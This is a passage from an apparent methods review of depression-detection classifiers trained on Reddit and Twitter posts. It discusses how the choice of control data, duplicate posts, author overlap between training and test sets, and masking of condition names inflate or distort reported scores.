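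The second study also shows why it mattered that the 2008 comparison included only women. Men wrote 28% of the English depression posts and 37% of the Spanish ones. Comparing the two forums without accounting for gender would therefore compare a mixed group with one that consists almost entirely of women. Beléndez and colleagues found that women used more pronouns than men, so including men could hide part of a real difference.

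People with another illness can also be depressed. *Mental health at different stages of cancer survival* used a classifier to find depression-related posts by cancer survivors on Reddit, then analyzed the topics of 14,558 posts. Short-term survivors wrote depression-related posts more often than long-term survivors. One of the main topics was coping with the side effects of treatment, so the classifier may have labeled some posts about physical exhaustion as depression-related. Even so, a researcher who labels every post in a cancer forum as negative will train a model to classify some depressed people as not depressed.

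### Six classifiers and one test set

Pirina and Çöltekin (2018), in *Identifying depression on Reddit*, measured how much the choice of training data affects a classifier. They wanted to repeat the comparison with breast cancer, but the original control posts were not available, so they collected new ones from Reddit. They worked with seven sets of 400 training posts:

- **Depression forums:** posts that Ramirez-Esparza and colleagues had collected.
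- **Non-depression forums:** posts that Anastasia Gorbunova had collected for a master's thesis, which stood in for the missing controls.
- **Depression subreddit:** posts from a large Reddit forum where people seek support for depression.
- **Breast cancer subreddit:** posts from a Reddit forum about breast cancer.
- **Family and friends:** posts from Reddit forums for advice about relationships, which the researchers expected to be closer in topic to the depression posts.
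- **Everyday posts, diagnosed:** posts in other forums by people who had used a phrase such as "I was just diagnosed with depression" in the depression subreddit.
- **Everyday posts, controls:** posts from the same range of forums by people who had not posted in the depression subreddit during the period studied.

To build the diagnosed set, Pirina and Çöltekin looked for posts written within a month of the diagnosis statement and skipped related forums, such as those for anxiety and mental health. They did not check the statements by hand, so some users may never have had a diagnosis. They used only one post per user in each experiment. For testing, they collected another 400 everyday posts by diagnosed people and 400 by controls.

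Each classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM). It assigns a weight to every short sequence of letters or words, adds up the weights for a post and flags the post if the total is high enough. The researchers also tried logistic regression and neural networks, which did worse.

They first scored each classifier by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training posts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the other, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They then scored the classifier on the 800 everyday posts. The F1 scores are percentages.

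| Positives | Negatives | Cross-validation F1 | F1 on everyday posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression forums | Non-depression forums | 94.75 | 64.05 |
| Depression subreddit | Breast cancer subreddit | 98.62 | 56.88 |
| Depression subreddit | Family and friends | 92.25 | 55.62 |
| Depression subreddit | Everyday posts, controls | 91.75 | 56.48 |
| Everyday posts, diagnosed | Everyday posts, controls | 68.12 | 67.49 |
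| Both depression sets | The three sets from non-depression, breast cancer, and family and friends forums | 91.40 | 58.28 |

The classifier trained with breast cancer posts as negatives gets an almost perfect score in cross-validation, but its score falls by nearly 42 points on everyday posts. Training on everyday posts instead gives a mediocre cross-validation score that hardly changes on new posts of the same kind.

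### Why the scores fell

Judging by the table, the poor scores on everyday posts come mainly from the positives rather than from the breast cancer posts. Three classifiers took their positives from the same depression subreddit and each used a different kind of negative, yet they scored nearly the same on everyday posts (56.88, 55.62 and 56.48). Even negatives collected in the same way as those in the test set did not improve the score.

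Changing the positive examples made a much larger difference. When Pirina and Çöltekin kept the everyday controls but replaced the depression subreddit posts with everyday posts by diagnosed people, F1 on the test set rose from 56.48 to 67.49. Posts in a depression subreddit are about depression, so a classifier trained on them can learn to detect the topic, which helps little when a diagnosed person is writing about a film or a broken laptop.

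Using breast cancer posts as negatives contributes to the misleading cross-validation score. The classifier scored 91.75 in cross-validation with everyday controls and 98.62 with breast cancer posts, but the extra seven points brought no clear gain on everyday posts. Even with everyday controls, the score fell 35 points between cross-validation and everyday posts, about five sixths of the fall with breast cancer negatives.

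Negatives from family and friendship forums did not solve the problem either. This matters for newer work such as *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, which still took its positives from r/depression and searched Reddit for words like "sad" and "friendship" to find negatives. These negatives may be emotionally closer to the positives, but the positives are still posts by people who came to talk about depression.

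The remaining rows are harder to interpret. Training on the older forum posts gave 64.05, the best result of any training set not drawn from everyday posts. But both the positives and the negatives had changed, so the table cannot show which change was responsible. Pooling data from several forums gave 58.28, only slightly better than pairing the depression subreddit with any single kind of negative.

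Half the test posts are positive, so calling every post positive would give an F1 of 66.7. Five of the six classifiers did worse than this, and the best beat it by less than one point. They may still have learned something. Pirina and Çöltekin report that precision and recall were rather balanced. If the two were equal on the test set, the classifier with breast cancer negatives flagged 400 posts, 228 of them correctly. Flagging 400 posts at random would get about 200 right and would almost never get as many as 228.

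F1 cannot establish this on its own, though. A program that flagged 66% of the posts at random would also score 57. A score above 66.7 does not guarantee a useful classifier either. A classifier that flagged nearly every post could reach 67.5 with only about 52% of its flags correct, while one with equal precision and recall would need about 67% correct to get the same score. Publishing the counts of true and false positives and negatives would have settled the question.

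A result of 67% is modest, but many of the test posts probably contained no sign of depression. The classifier may have relied partly on topic, because diagnosed people and controls could have favoured different forums within the same range. A more recent language model might do better than an SVM trained on 800 posts.

Researchers still use data from this project as a benchmark. *Depression detection in social media posts using affective and social norm features* (2023) describes a version with 1,293 "depression-indicative" posts and 548 "standard" ones. Since 70% of the posts are depression-indicative, a classifier that gives every post that label gets an F1 of 0.82. The standard posts are also longer than the depression-indicative ones, while the reverse is true in RSDD, so a classifier that learned to use length on one dataset would make errors on the other.

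### How "I" can stand in for depression

Using other diseases as negatives can let a classifier use self-reporting as a shortcut for depression, even when the data doesn't come from forums. PHM2017 is a set of tweets about six conditions that Karisani and Agichtein sorted by who is ill. About 449 of its 1,213 depression tweets (37%) are self-reports, compared with about 156 of the 5,979 tweets about the other five conditions (2.6%).

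Suppose a researcher uses the depression self-reports as positives, takes negatives from the tweets about other diseases, and deletes the names of all six conditions. A rule that flags any tweet in which the author reports their own illness uses no information specific to depression. The table shows how well this rule would perform with several choices of data.

| Positives | Negatives | F1 of the rule | F1 of calling everything positive |
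|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,213 depression tweets | All 5,979 other-disease tweets | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 449 depression self-reports | All 5,979 other-disease tweets | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 449 depression self-reports | 449 random other-disease tweets | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 449 depression self-reports | 156 other-disease self-reports | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The rule is almost perfect when the data contain equal numbers of depression self-reports and random tweets about other diseases. It would also flag someone who tweeted about their own stroke, but only about 12 of the 449 negatives are such self-reports, so these mistakes would hardly affect the score.

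A program that looks only for "I", "me" and "my" would do somewhat worse, because these words also appear in "My grandpa has Alzheimer's" and in jokes about nearly having a heart attack. To use invented figures, if they appeared in 90% of the depression self-reports and 30% of the other tweets, the F1 would be 0.82 with groups of equal size. A real classifier could combine these words with phrases such as "I have" and get closer to the rule in the table.

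### Comparing self-reports with self-reports

The last row of the table shows a way to fix the problem, which is to use people who say they have another illness as the negatives. The rule then flags everyone, so it can't separate the two groups. A classifier has to find some difference between them other than the self-report.

The difficulty is that few negatives remain, as these approximate counts show.

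| Condition | Tweets | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1,213 | 449 |
| Heart attack | 1,219 | 49 |
| Cancer | 1,242 | 37 |
| Stroke | 1,222 | 37 |
| Parkinson's disease | 1,040 | 21 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,256 | 13 |

If a researcher set aside a fifth of the data for testing, the test set would contain about 31 self-reports of other diseases, including two or three from people with Alzheimer's disease. A classifier that correctly rejected 25 of the 31 would have a success rate of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 91%. That interval is too wide to distinguish two models that differ by a few percentage points.

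An enlarged version of PHM2017 does not immediately solve this. *A Novel Approach to Train Diverse Types of Language Models* (2022) used 15,742 of its tweets, covering ten diseases. Of those tweets, 4,228 were labeled as health mentions. The health-mention label does not distinguish the author's illness from someone else's, so a researcher would have to reread those tweets to find the self-reports.

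Self-reports would be easier to collect for illnesses that people often tweet about having. *A Scalable Framework to Detect Personal Health Mentions on Twitter* (2015) examined 100 tweets for each of 34 health issues. Of the insomnia tweets, 69 were about the author's own condition and one was about someone else's. For Down syndrome, the numbers were 1 and 21. At the insomnia rate, about 650 tweets would yield 449 self-reports. Cancer would require about 15,000 tweets at the 3% rate in PHM2017. The two samples are not fully comparable, because the 2015 study kept only tweets with a location, which removed many posts by organisations.

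Insomnia is a poor choice for another reason, since it is a common symptom of depression. Allergies and migraines are also mostly self-reported, but an allergy seldom causes the fear and need for support that made breast cancer attractive as a comparison. The ideal comparison illness would be distressing, often reported by the people who have it, and common in the same age groups as depression. Perhaps no single illness meets all these criteria, which is a reason to use several.

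### Putting the other illness in both groups

Another way to remove the effect of disease vocabulary is to study only people with the other illness and compare those who become depressed with those who do not. *Exploring Social Media for Early Detection of Depression in COVID-19 Patients* (2023) did this with Twitter users who reported having COVID-19.

The 1,776 positives had posted more than three tweets indicating depression, starting at least two weeks after their COVID-19 diagnosis, and none before it. Depression followed the diagnosis by an average of 59 days. The 8,880 controls had reported COVID-19 but never mentioned depression. For each positive, the researchers chose five controls with a similar number of tweets. They used only tweets from before the signs of depression began, so the classifier could not rely on the tweets that had produced the label.

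Words about COVID-19 are much less useful as a shortcut for a classifier here, because both groups have reason to use them. Both groups have also disclosed an illness. However, matching on the number of tweets does not control for age or sex, and the label still depends on whether people talk about depression.

The same design would suit breast cancer, with patients who later report a depression diagnosis as the positives and other patients as the negatives. This would test more directly than a comparison with breast cancer forums whether a classifier can tell depression from the ordinary distress of being ill. It would need many patients, because only some will become depressed and say so.

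### Training on several diseases

Researchers also train classifiers on several diseases for a different purpose, to recognise posts that report a person's illness, whichever disease it is. Tweets about people who have depression or cancer are then positives, while metaphors, opinions and general worries about either disease are negatives. If a classifier trained on one disease works on another, it must have learned something that reports of the two diseases share.

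*A Scalable Framework to Detect Personal Health Mentions on Twitter* tested this with 1,000 tweets each about cancer, depression, hypertension and leukaemia. The researchers used a simple word-based classifier and added features for grammar, punctuation, links and hashtags. In the grammatical features, they replaced the name of each illness with the word "diagnosis", so that "have cancer" and "have leukaemia" counted as the same pattern.

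The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random scores roughly the share of positives in the data. That share differs between diseases, so scores can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Trained on | Tested on cancer | Tested on depression | Tested on hypertension | Tested on leukaemia |
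|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.732 | 0.528 | 0.552 | 0.869 |
| Depression | 0.441 | 0.663 | 0.611 | 0.821 |
| Hypertension | 0.451 | 0.646 | 0.664 | 0.726 |
| Leukaemia | 0.638 | 0.603 | 0.559 | 0.936 |
| A mixture of the other diseases | 0.625 | 0.618 | 0.626 | 0.831 |

A classifier trained on tweets about high blood pressure recognised reports of depression almost as well as one trained on depression (0.646 compared with 0.663). Much of what the depression classifier learned must therefore have been about reporting illness in general.

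The researchers noticed that classifiers transferred best between diseases with similar proportions of reports about the tweet's author. In PHM2017, depression and hypertension tweets are more often about the author, while cancer and leukaemia tweets are more often about someone else. Pronouns made up more than half of the ten most informative features, which fits this imbalance.

The balance between tweets about the author and tweets about other people only partly explains the results. The depression classifier did much better than the hypertension classifier on leukaemia, although both were trained mainly on tweets by people writing about themselves. Cancer is also an unusual test because the word can mean a sign of the zodiac or be used as an insult, and neither use appears in the depression tweets used for training.

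Training on a mixture of diseases made the classifier more dependable, but not the best at any one disease. When the total number of training tweets stayed the same, a classifier trained on a mixture that included depression scored 0.645 on depression, compared with 0.663 for one trained on depression tweets alone. With all the available tweets from the four diseases, the mixed classifier scored 0.681, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Classifiers trained on a mixture tended to do better than those trained on one disease when tested on 30 diseases absent from the training data.

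The researchers then tested the four-disease classifier on 100 tweets about each of the 34 health issues, including the four it was trained on. About 44% of the tweets were positive, and the classifier reached a precision of 0.77 at a recall of 0.40. Karisani and Agichtein later described this result as 77% accuracy, but at that setting the classifier missed 60% of the positive tweets. Its area under the curve was 0.685, which rose to 0.753 when the researchers counted all the tweets that annotators had disagreed about as positive and fell to 0.594 when they counted them as negative.

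Later researchers used language models instead of word counts. *Incorporating Emotions into Health Mention Classification Task on Social Media* (2022) trained the language model BERT on one collection of health posts, then trained and tested it on another. On tweets about flu, a model trained first on PHM2017 reached a macro-F1 of 84.98, compared with 85.15 for one trained first on a dataset of emotions. On PHM2017 itself, training first on emotions gave 81.29 and training first on flu tweets gave 79.53. Starting with health posts was therefore no better than starting with emotions in these two cases, though it was slightly better on some other datasets.

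Every model was trained further on the target collection, so these scores do not show how it would perform on a disease absent from its training data. The study also included SELF2020, which *Multi-task Learning for Personal Health Mention Detection on Social Media* (2022) describes as a random sample, chosen to avoid disease-specific features. Starting with SELF2020 gave slightly lower scores than starting with PHM2017 on all three other datasets where both were tried, so variety in the initial training data had no visible benefit once the model was also trained on examples from the target collection.

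## Removing clues that the labelling leaves in the text

A dataset with well-chosen positives and negatives can still leak its labels, for example through diagnosis statements left in the text or copies of the same post in both the training and test data. Researchers can prevent much of this by preparing the data in the right order.

1. **Delete the posts that earned the label.** For a user-level label, this means the diagnosis statement and any other post by the same person that matches the search pattern.
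2. **Remove posts in mental health forums.** The same rule has to apply to positives and negatives, as it did in RSDD.
3. **Mask the names of conditions in what remains.** The list should include variants such as "depressed" and common abbreviations.
4. **Remove duplicates.** Reposts with small changes count as duplicates too.
5. **Split the data into training and test parts.** All posts by one author go into the same part, and so do all pieces and altered copies of one post.
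6. **Augment or oversample the training part only.** Oversampling repeats examples from a small class, and augmentation adds altered copies of them.

Masking comes before the search for duplicates because masking can create new duplicates. "Does anyone else's depression get worse at night?" and "Does anyone else's anxiety get worse at night?" become identical once the condition names are masked, although their labels differ.

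Removing forum posts works only when the labels apply to users. When each post gets its label from the forum where it appeared, removing those posts would delete every positive example, so of the two methods, researchers can use only masking.

### Withholding the depression forums

In *Detecting Linguistic Traces of Depression in Topic-Restricted Text*, Wolohan, Hiraga and colleagues (2018) measured how much a classifier depends on posts about depression. They were concerned that a classifier trained on people who discuss their depression openly might fail to recognise people who avoid the subject because of stigma.

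The researchers labelled 4,947 Reddit users as depressed for starting a thread in r/depression. Their controls were 7,159 users who had started a thread in r/AskReddit, a large forum for general questions. To check the depression label, two of the researchers read 150 posts from r/depression, and both judged that 147 showed at least a self-diagnosis of depression-like symptoms.

The researchers downloaded everything the depressed users and controls had posted, about 149 million words, and made a second version of the data without posts and comments from 17 forums related to depression. This removed 13.5% of the depressed users' words but only 0.3% of the controls'. Users needed at least 1,000 words to stay in the study, so 623 depressed users and six controls were excluded.

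The best classifier was an SVM that used words, word pairs, short letter sequences and counts from LIWC, a program that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | All posts | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| All posts | Depression forums withheld | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.648 |
| Depression forums withheld | Depression forums withheld | 0.787 | 0.752 | 0.681 |

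The AUC of the classifier trained on all posts fell by 0.054 when posts from depression forums were removed from the test data. Training without those posts recovered about a third of the loss. The first classifier had therefore relied partly on talk about depression and made too little use of other clues.

The drop in F1 is slightly misleading. So many depressed users dropped out that their share of all users fell from 41% to 38%, which alone lowers the F1 of a classifier that labels everyone depressed from 0.58 to 0.55. AUC does not depend on this share, so it gives a fairer comparison. The users who dropped out may also have been easier to recognise, since they wrote mostly in depression forums.

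An AUC of 0.752 without the forums is still well above chance, but it may not come entirely from signs of depression. Names of treatments and medicines, such as "therapist" and "Prozac", were the largest group among the words most typical of the depressed users. Withholding posts from 17 forums does not remove mentions of Prozac elsewhere on Reddit. Wolohan and colleagues also kept the posts used to label the controls, so a classifier could learn to recognise people who post questions on r/AskReddit. That clue is probably weak, because many of the depressed users posted there too.

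### Copies and authors on both sides of the split

A random split scatters related texts across the training and test data. Suppose a test post belongs to a group of k related posts, such as copies of one original or posts by one author, and a share t of all posts goes into training. The chance that at least one of its relatives is in the training data is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − t)^(k − 1)

If 80% of the posts are randomly assigned to training, the chance that a test post shares its author with at least one training post is 80% for an author with two posts, 96% for three and 99.8% for five. If all of an author's posts have the same label, a classifier can score well by recognising mentions of their job or dog, or their favourite phrases.

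Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, measured the effect of copies using Reddit posts of at least 500 words from six mental health forums. A common way to prepare such data is to cut long posts into pieces, repeat pieces from the smaller classes until all classes are the same size, and split the pieces at random into training and test data. Pieces of one post, and exact copies of one piece, can then appear in both.

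Hammad and Rababah compared this with a corrected procedure. They split the posts first, cut them up afterwards and oversampled only the training part.

| Classifier | Macro-F1, split last | Macro-F1, split first | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 | 0.290 |
| Linear SVM | 0.834 | 0.633 | 0.201 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.028 |

The fall from 0.96 to 0.67 is for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can memorise individual examples more easily than logistic regression. Correcting the faulty split cut XGBoost's lead over logistic regression from 0.274 to 0.012 and moved the SVM from second place to last. Leakage can therefore mislead researchers about which model to use, as well as how well it works.

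Oversampling causes the most trouble for rare classes because it repeats their posts most often. In a version of the task with five forums, the test set had 2,909 posts from the borderline personality disorder forum and 67 from the schizophrenia forum. Balancing classes in those proportions means using each schizophrenia post about 43 times.

The experiment changed the order of both cutting and oversampling, so it cannot show which caused more of the inflation. The corrected split also divides the data by post rather than by author, so some people may still have had posts on both sides of the split. *MATCHA*, the Chinese dataset of several disorders, avoids this in its experiments by splitting the data by user.

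#### Altered copies

A search for duplicates easily finds exact copies but often misses altered ones. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, using 262,276 Reddit records they had merged from five public collections. The labels were anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, and came mostly from the forums where people had posted. Only 149,195 records were original posts. The other 113,081 were copies with some words deleted or replaced by synonyms, made to enlarge the three smaller classes. The 35,000 schizophrenia records came from 500 posts.

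The researchers first split the records at random, with 80% for training and 10% for testing, and checked the split in two ways. For the first check, they compared the five-word sequences in each pair of posts and flagged a test record if the sequences it shared with any one training record made up at least 80% of the distinct sequences in the two combined. This flagged 29.1% of the test records.

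They then traced each altered copy to its original. They counted a test record as linked if the training data contained its original or another copy of that original.

| Class | Test records | Linked to training data |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 4,000 | 99.5% |
| Depression | 6,000 | 94.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 3,500 | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 12,728 | 0% |
| All | 26,228 | 50.2% |

Removing the near-duplicates would not have solved the problem, because 30.0% of the remaining test records were still linked to the training data. These links remained because changing one word breaks up to five of the five-word sequences that the check compares. A post of 100 words contains 96 such sequences. If someone replaces m words that are far apart, the overlap with the original is (96 − 5m) / (96 + 5m), which is 0.81 for two replacements and 0.73 for three. The check would therefore miss a copy with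 three new words, although a classifier could still easily match it to its original.

The file did not record which post each copy came from, so Boulila and colleagues assumed it was the most similar original in the same class. Some of these guesses may be wrong, but nearly every copy had a very close match.

For their corrected split, they divided only the original posts, then added copies of the training posts to the training set and discarded all other copies. F1 for schizophrenia fell from close to 1 on the random split to between 0.62 and 0.77 on the corrected one, depending on the model. A few reposts remained, but excluding every test post flagged by either a word-based or a meaning-based search changed macro-F1 by less than 0.001.

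Augmentation was still useful. A simple word-based classifier trained only on original posts had a macro-F1 of 0.489 and an F1 of 0.06 for schizophrenia. Adding altered copies of the training posts raised these scores to 0.748 and 0.68. Researchers can therefore still use augmentation, as long as they split the data before augmenting it.

Boulila and colleagues could not check whether any author appeared on both sides of the split, because the merged file no longer contained author names. Anyone who combines public datasets should keep author, post and source identifiers, at least in coded form, until the split is finished.

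### Masking the names of conditions

Using the corrected split, Boulila and colleagues masked words in the test posts and reran their best system, which averages the predictions of three language models. Two of the models had extra training on mental health text. The researchers first masked Reddit terms such as "subreddit" and "throwaway", then also masked the names of conditions and related words, such as "depressed", "suicidal" and "antipsychotics".

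| Test posts | Macro-F1 | Anxiety | Depression | Schizophrenia | Suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Reddit terms masked | 0.845 | 0.884 | 0.756 | 0.772 | 0.968 |
| Reddit terms and condition names masked | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.537 | 0.965 |
| Total loss | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.227 | 0.004 |

Schizophrenia accounts for more than 60% of the fall in macro-F1, but it has only 75 test posts. Average F1 over the other three classes falls from 0.870 to 0.825. The system therefore used the names, but it depended on them less for depression than for anxiety or schizophrenia.

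The tiny loss for suicidal ideation is less impressive than it looks, because this class makes up 85% of the test posts. A program that labelled every post as suicidal ideation would have an F1 of 0.92 for the class, regardless of the posts' wording.

The models were not trained on masked posts, which may have made the drop in score larger. Boulila and colleagues therefore also looked at the 54.6% of test posts that name no condition, which were left unaltered, and found a macro-F1 of 0.792. They consider this the better estimate of how the system performs when people do not name their condition. But posts that name no condition may also differ from the others in length, topic or mix of classes, so the gap between 0.844 and 0.792 does not measure the effect of the names alone.

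#### Deleting a name or replacing it

Researchers can delete the name of a condition or replace it with a neutral marker. Huynh and Pham chose deletion for their test on four mental health forums because markers can also reveal the label. If people often name a condition in a depression forum but never do in a travel forum, a classifier could use three markers in a post to identify it as coming from the depression forum, even with the names removed.

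Deleting the names of conditions leaves a smaller clue. In Huynh and Pham's data, anxiety posts contained the name of their condition more often than the other posts did, so they lost more words and became slightly shorter. Deletion can also break sentences, and the missing word after "I was diagnosed with" is easy to guess.

After the names were masked, the small language model that Huynh and Pham had trained on these forums found only 42% of the anxiety posts. It found 93% of the depression posts, but only about half of its depression labels were correct. Without the word "anxiety", it often defaulted to depression, the largest class in the training data.

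### What a masking test can show

A fall in the score shows that the trained model used the masked words, unless the fall came from the damage that deleting any words does to the text. Deleting the same number of random words is a simple way to check. In a separate experiment, Boulila and colleagues removed five random words from each of 282 posts that all three of their models had classified correctly. The combined prediction stayed correct 98.3% of the time. For 98 harder posts, on which one of the models had been wrong, it stayed correct 88.4% of the time, so deleting random words has some effect, mainly on harder posts.

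A classifier that performs worse when names are masked only in the test text may not need those names. It may have relied on them because they were easier to use than other clues, as the recovery after retraining in Wolohan and colleagues' study suggests. To find out, researchers have to mask the training text too. Huynh and Pham propose training the same model twice, once on the full text and once on the masked text, and comparing how much each version depends on the names.

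An unchanged score is harder to interpret. It rules out heavy dependence on the listed words, but the model may be using other words, such as "Zoloft" when "depression" has been removed, or clues of style, topic or source.

*MATCHA* trained word-based classifiers to separate users of disorder forums on the Chinese platform Weibo from controls, once with posts from the forums and once with posts from the same groups' ordinary timelines. It averaged the results over seven disorders.

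| Posts | Contain a disorder name or clinical term | Macro-F1, unaltered | Macro-F1, terms masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder forums | 19.7% | 0.953 | 0.936 |
| Ordinary timelines | 4.6% | 0.842 | 0.833 |

Masking clinical terms hardly changed either score, but this does not show that the classifiers had learned how people with these disorders write. The researchers had found their controls by searching for 20 everyday words, including "breakfast", "shopping" and "hot pot", and the masking left these words in the text. A classifier could therefore learn to label people who write about hot pot as controls. The researchers say that the test predicts membership of the groups they collected, not a diagnosis.

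This example also shows that labelling can leave clues in the negatives. Anyone who selects controls by keyword should mask those keywords as well, or use posts that did not match the search.

Clues from a post's source and style are harder to mask because no list of words covers them. Boulila and colleagues read some of the original schizophrenia posts and found a few that described patients in the third person, like clinical notes. A model could learn to recognise that style. Their merged file did not record which collection each post came from, so they could not test whether differences between the collections helped the models. Hassan masked whole parts of speech. This hides more of the topic than deleting a list of names, but it still leaves clues such as sentence length.

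### Keeping the symptoms

The opposite risk is deleting too much. People who are depressed have good reason to write about depression, and some of what they write describes symptoms that a clinician would want to know about. Take this invented post:

> My depression is back. I've barely slept for a week, and the Zoloft isn't helping.

| Rule | What remains |
|---|---|
| Delete names of conditions | "My is back. I've barely slept for a week, and the Zoloft isn't helping." |
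| Also delete names of treatments | "My is back. I've barely slept for a week, and the isn't helping." |
| Also delete words for symptoms | "My is back. I've barely for a week, and the isn't helping." |
| Delete the whole post | Nothing |

If a post names depression and also clearly reports bad sleep, deleting only the name preserves that report, which would be lost if the whole post were deleted for mentioning depression or appearing in a depression forum. Huynh and Pham deliberately kept words for symptoms in their masked text. Similarly, Hammad and Rababah's word list for selecting the most informative passages of long posts left out the names of disorders but kept words such as "panic", "sleep" and "voices".

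Wolohan and colleagues' word counts suggest how much of the difference between depressed users and controls can disappear when whole posts are removed. When the researchers withheld the depression forums, depressed users' lead over controls in words for sadness shrank by about 55%, and their lead in the use of "I" shrank by about 30%, based on the midpoints of the estimates. A classifier that used only LIWC categories, not individual words, fell from an F1 of 0.680 to 0.613, a larger loss than that of any classifier with access to the words.

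These results show that the withheld posts contained more than the word "depression". They do not prove that the researchers deleted symptoms, because people may mention symptoms more when they are writing in a depression forum.

The right amount of deletion depends on the people and posts that the classifier will meet:

- **Finding people who have never named their condition.** The test should contain no diagnosis statements, posts from mental health forums or names of conditions, because these people's posts will not contain them. Descriptions of symptoms should stay.
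- **Sorting posts within a depression forum.** A moderator who wants to see the most worrying posts first should keep the full text. Members will use the same words when the classifier is running, so the words are not leakage.
- **Counting self-reports.** The name has to stay, because "I have depression" means nothing without it. The negatives then have to contain it too.
- **Studying how depression affects everyday language.** This calls for the strictest removal, including treatment names and forum posts, with the same rules for both groups.

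Even careful deletion only approximates the writing of people who have never disclosed their depression. Wolohan and colleagues created their "silent" users by taking people who had started a thread in r/depression and hiding those posts from the classifier. Someone who has never told anyone about their depression may write differently in their other posts too.

Researchers who are unsure how their classifier will be used can keep both versions of the text and report a score for each. Whether to remove duplicates from the test data, and whether to keep each author's posts and all copies of a post on the same side of the train/test split, depends less on the intended use. A classifier meant for new people has to be tested on people whose posts it has not seen.

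## Training on one kind of label and testing on another

Masking and deduplication remove the clues that researchers know about. A transfer test can expose others, because a shortcut created by one way of labelling is unlikely to work on data that someone labelled differently. In a clean test, only the labels change:

1. Collect two sets of posts from the same platform and period, with labels from different sources, such as self-reported diagnoses and annotators' judgements.
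2. Train the same kind of model on each set, using equal amounts of data and equal shares of positives.
3. Test both models on held-out posts from both sets, which gives four scores.
4. Compare the words or other features that each model relied on.

All four scores are necessary. If a model trained on the first set does badly on the second, the labels in the second set may be hard to predict from text. In that case, a model trained on the second set will do badly there too.

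A model can score lower after transfer even if it learned its training labels well. Suppose two labelling rules each mark 100 of the same 200 posts as positive, but agree on only 70 of those positives. A model that has learned the first rule perfectly gets 70 true positives, 30 false positives and 30 false negatives under the second. Its F1 is 0.70, and all its errors come from the disagreement between the rules.

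Few studies come close to this design. For example, Pirina and Çöltekin's classifiers did much worse on everyday posts, but the topic of the posts changed as well as the labels.

### Words and style under two kinds of label

Hassan tried to measure directly which features help predict each kind of label. The study covers 12,906 posts from four datasets, two labelled by people and two automatically.

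| Dataset | Posts | Source of labels | Meaning of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaddit test set, from Reddit | 715 | Annotators | The post expresses stress |
| Twitter-gold | 2,863 | Annotators | The tweet seems to express distress |
| Twitter-auto | 6,218 | Automatic | The author reported a diagnosis of depression, PTSD or anxiety |
| Reddit-combi | 3,110 | Automatic | The post came from certain forums or matched keywords |

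Hassan trained simple linear classifiers on three kinds of features, which the paper calls channels:

- **Words:** the 500 most informative sequences of three to five characters.
- **Grammar:** six measurements. Five depend on patterns in parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, and one is the share of absolutist words like "always".
- **Style:** 154 measurements of sentence rhythm, punctuation, negation and readability, together with counts of words in categories such as emotion and social life.

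The style channel partly reflects vocabulary, because 110 of its 154 measurements come from word categories. A post full of sad words will therefore affect it.

| Features (macro-F1) | Dreaddit, human | Twitter-gold, human | Twitter-auto | Reddit-combi, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.634 | 0.661 | 0.522 | 0.611 |
| Grammar | 0.561 | 0.586 | 0.463 | 0.579 |
| Style | 0.739 | 0.701 | 0.504 | 0.681 |
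| Words and style | 0.679 | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.658 |
| Grammar and style | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.455 | 0.689 |

To compare label sources without also comparing Reddit with Twitter, Hassan calculated a statistic from the two Twitter datasets alone. It takes the lead of style over words under human labels and subtracts the same lead under automatic labels:

(0.701 − 0.661) − (0.504 − 0.522) = 0.040 − (−0.018) = 0.058

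Classifiers using style scored four points higher than those using words when annotators had judged the tweets, but almost two points lower when the label came from the author's diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two gaps runs from 0.031 to 0.086. Hassan concludes that annotators respond to how people write, while vocabulary is more useful for predicting automatic labels.

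Adding word features to style features lowered the score by an average of 0.072 on the human-labelled datasets but raised it by an average of 0.020 on the automatically labelled ones. Among the latter, the score rose on Twitter-auto and fell on Reddit-combi.

#### Problems with the comparison

One of the two Twitter datasets labels distress in a tweet and the other labels the person who wrote it, so the same tweet can correctly be negative in the first and positive in the second. Both datasets also concern stress or distress, or several disorders at once, so the result may not hold for depression alone.

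Hassan also removed stress-related keywords from Twitter-gold to limit leakage, but does not report doing so for Twitter-auto. That removal alone could make words less useful for predicting the human labels.

A more serious difficulty is that no classifier did well on Twitter-auto. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that a classifier gets right, is 0.5 for guessing. On Twitter-auto it was 0.531 for words and 0.568 for style. By this measure, style was ahead under the automatic labels too, and by more than on Twitter-gold:

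(0.689 − 0.680) − (0.568 − 0.531) = 0.009 − 0.037 = −0.028

The statistic changes sign depending on whether it is calculated with macro-F1 or balanced accuracy, which weigh errors differently. It is therefore weak evidence about what helps a classifier score well on the labels.

The result also varies between platforms. On Twitter, the lead of grammar and style combined over words was 0.096 larger under human labels, but on Reddit it was about 0.02 smaller. Hassan's headline figure of 0.037 for all four datasets averages these two results.

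Hassan calculated the confidence intervals by resampling posts from the same four datasets, so they show how much the result might change with different posts but not with different datasets. A permutation test, which Hassan ran as a more conservative check, gave p = 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

It is also unclear how far this tested transfer. Hassan describes removing posts from a training pool if they also appeared in a test set, but does not say which kind of label the pool contained. Low scores on Twitter-auto would show a failure to transfer if the pool's labels came from annotators, but if they came from diagnoses, the scores would show that diagnosis-based labels were hard to learn.

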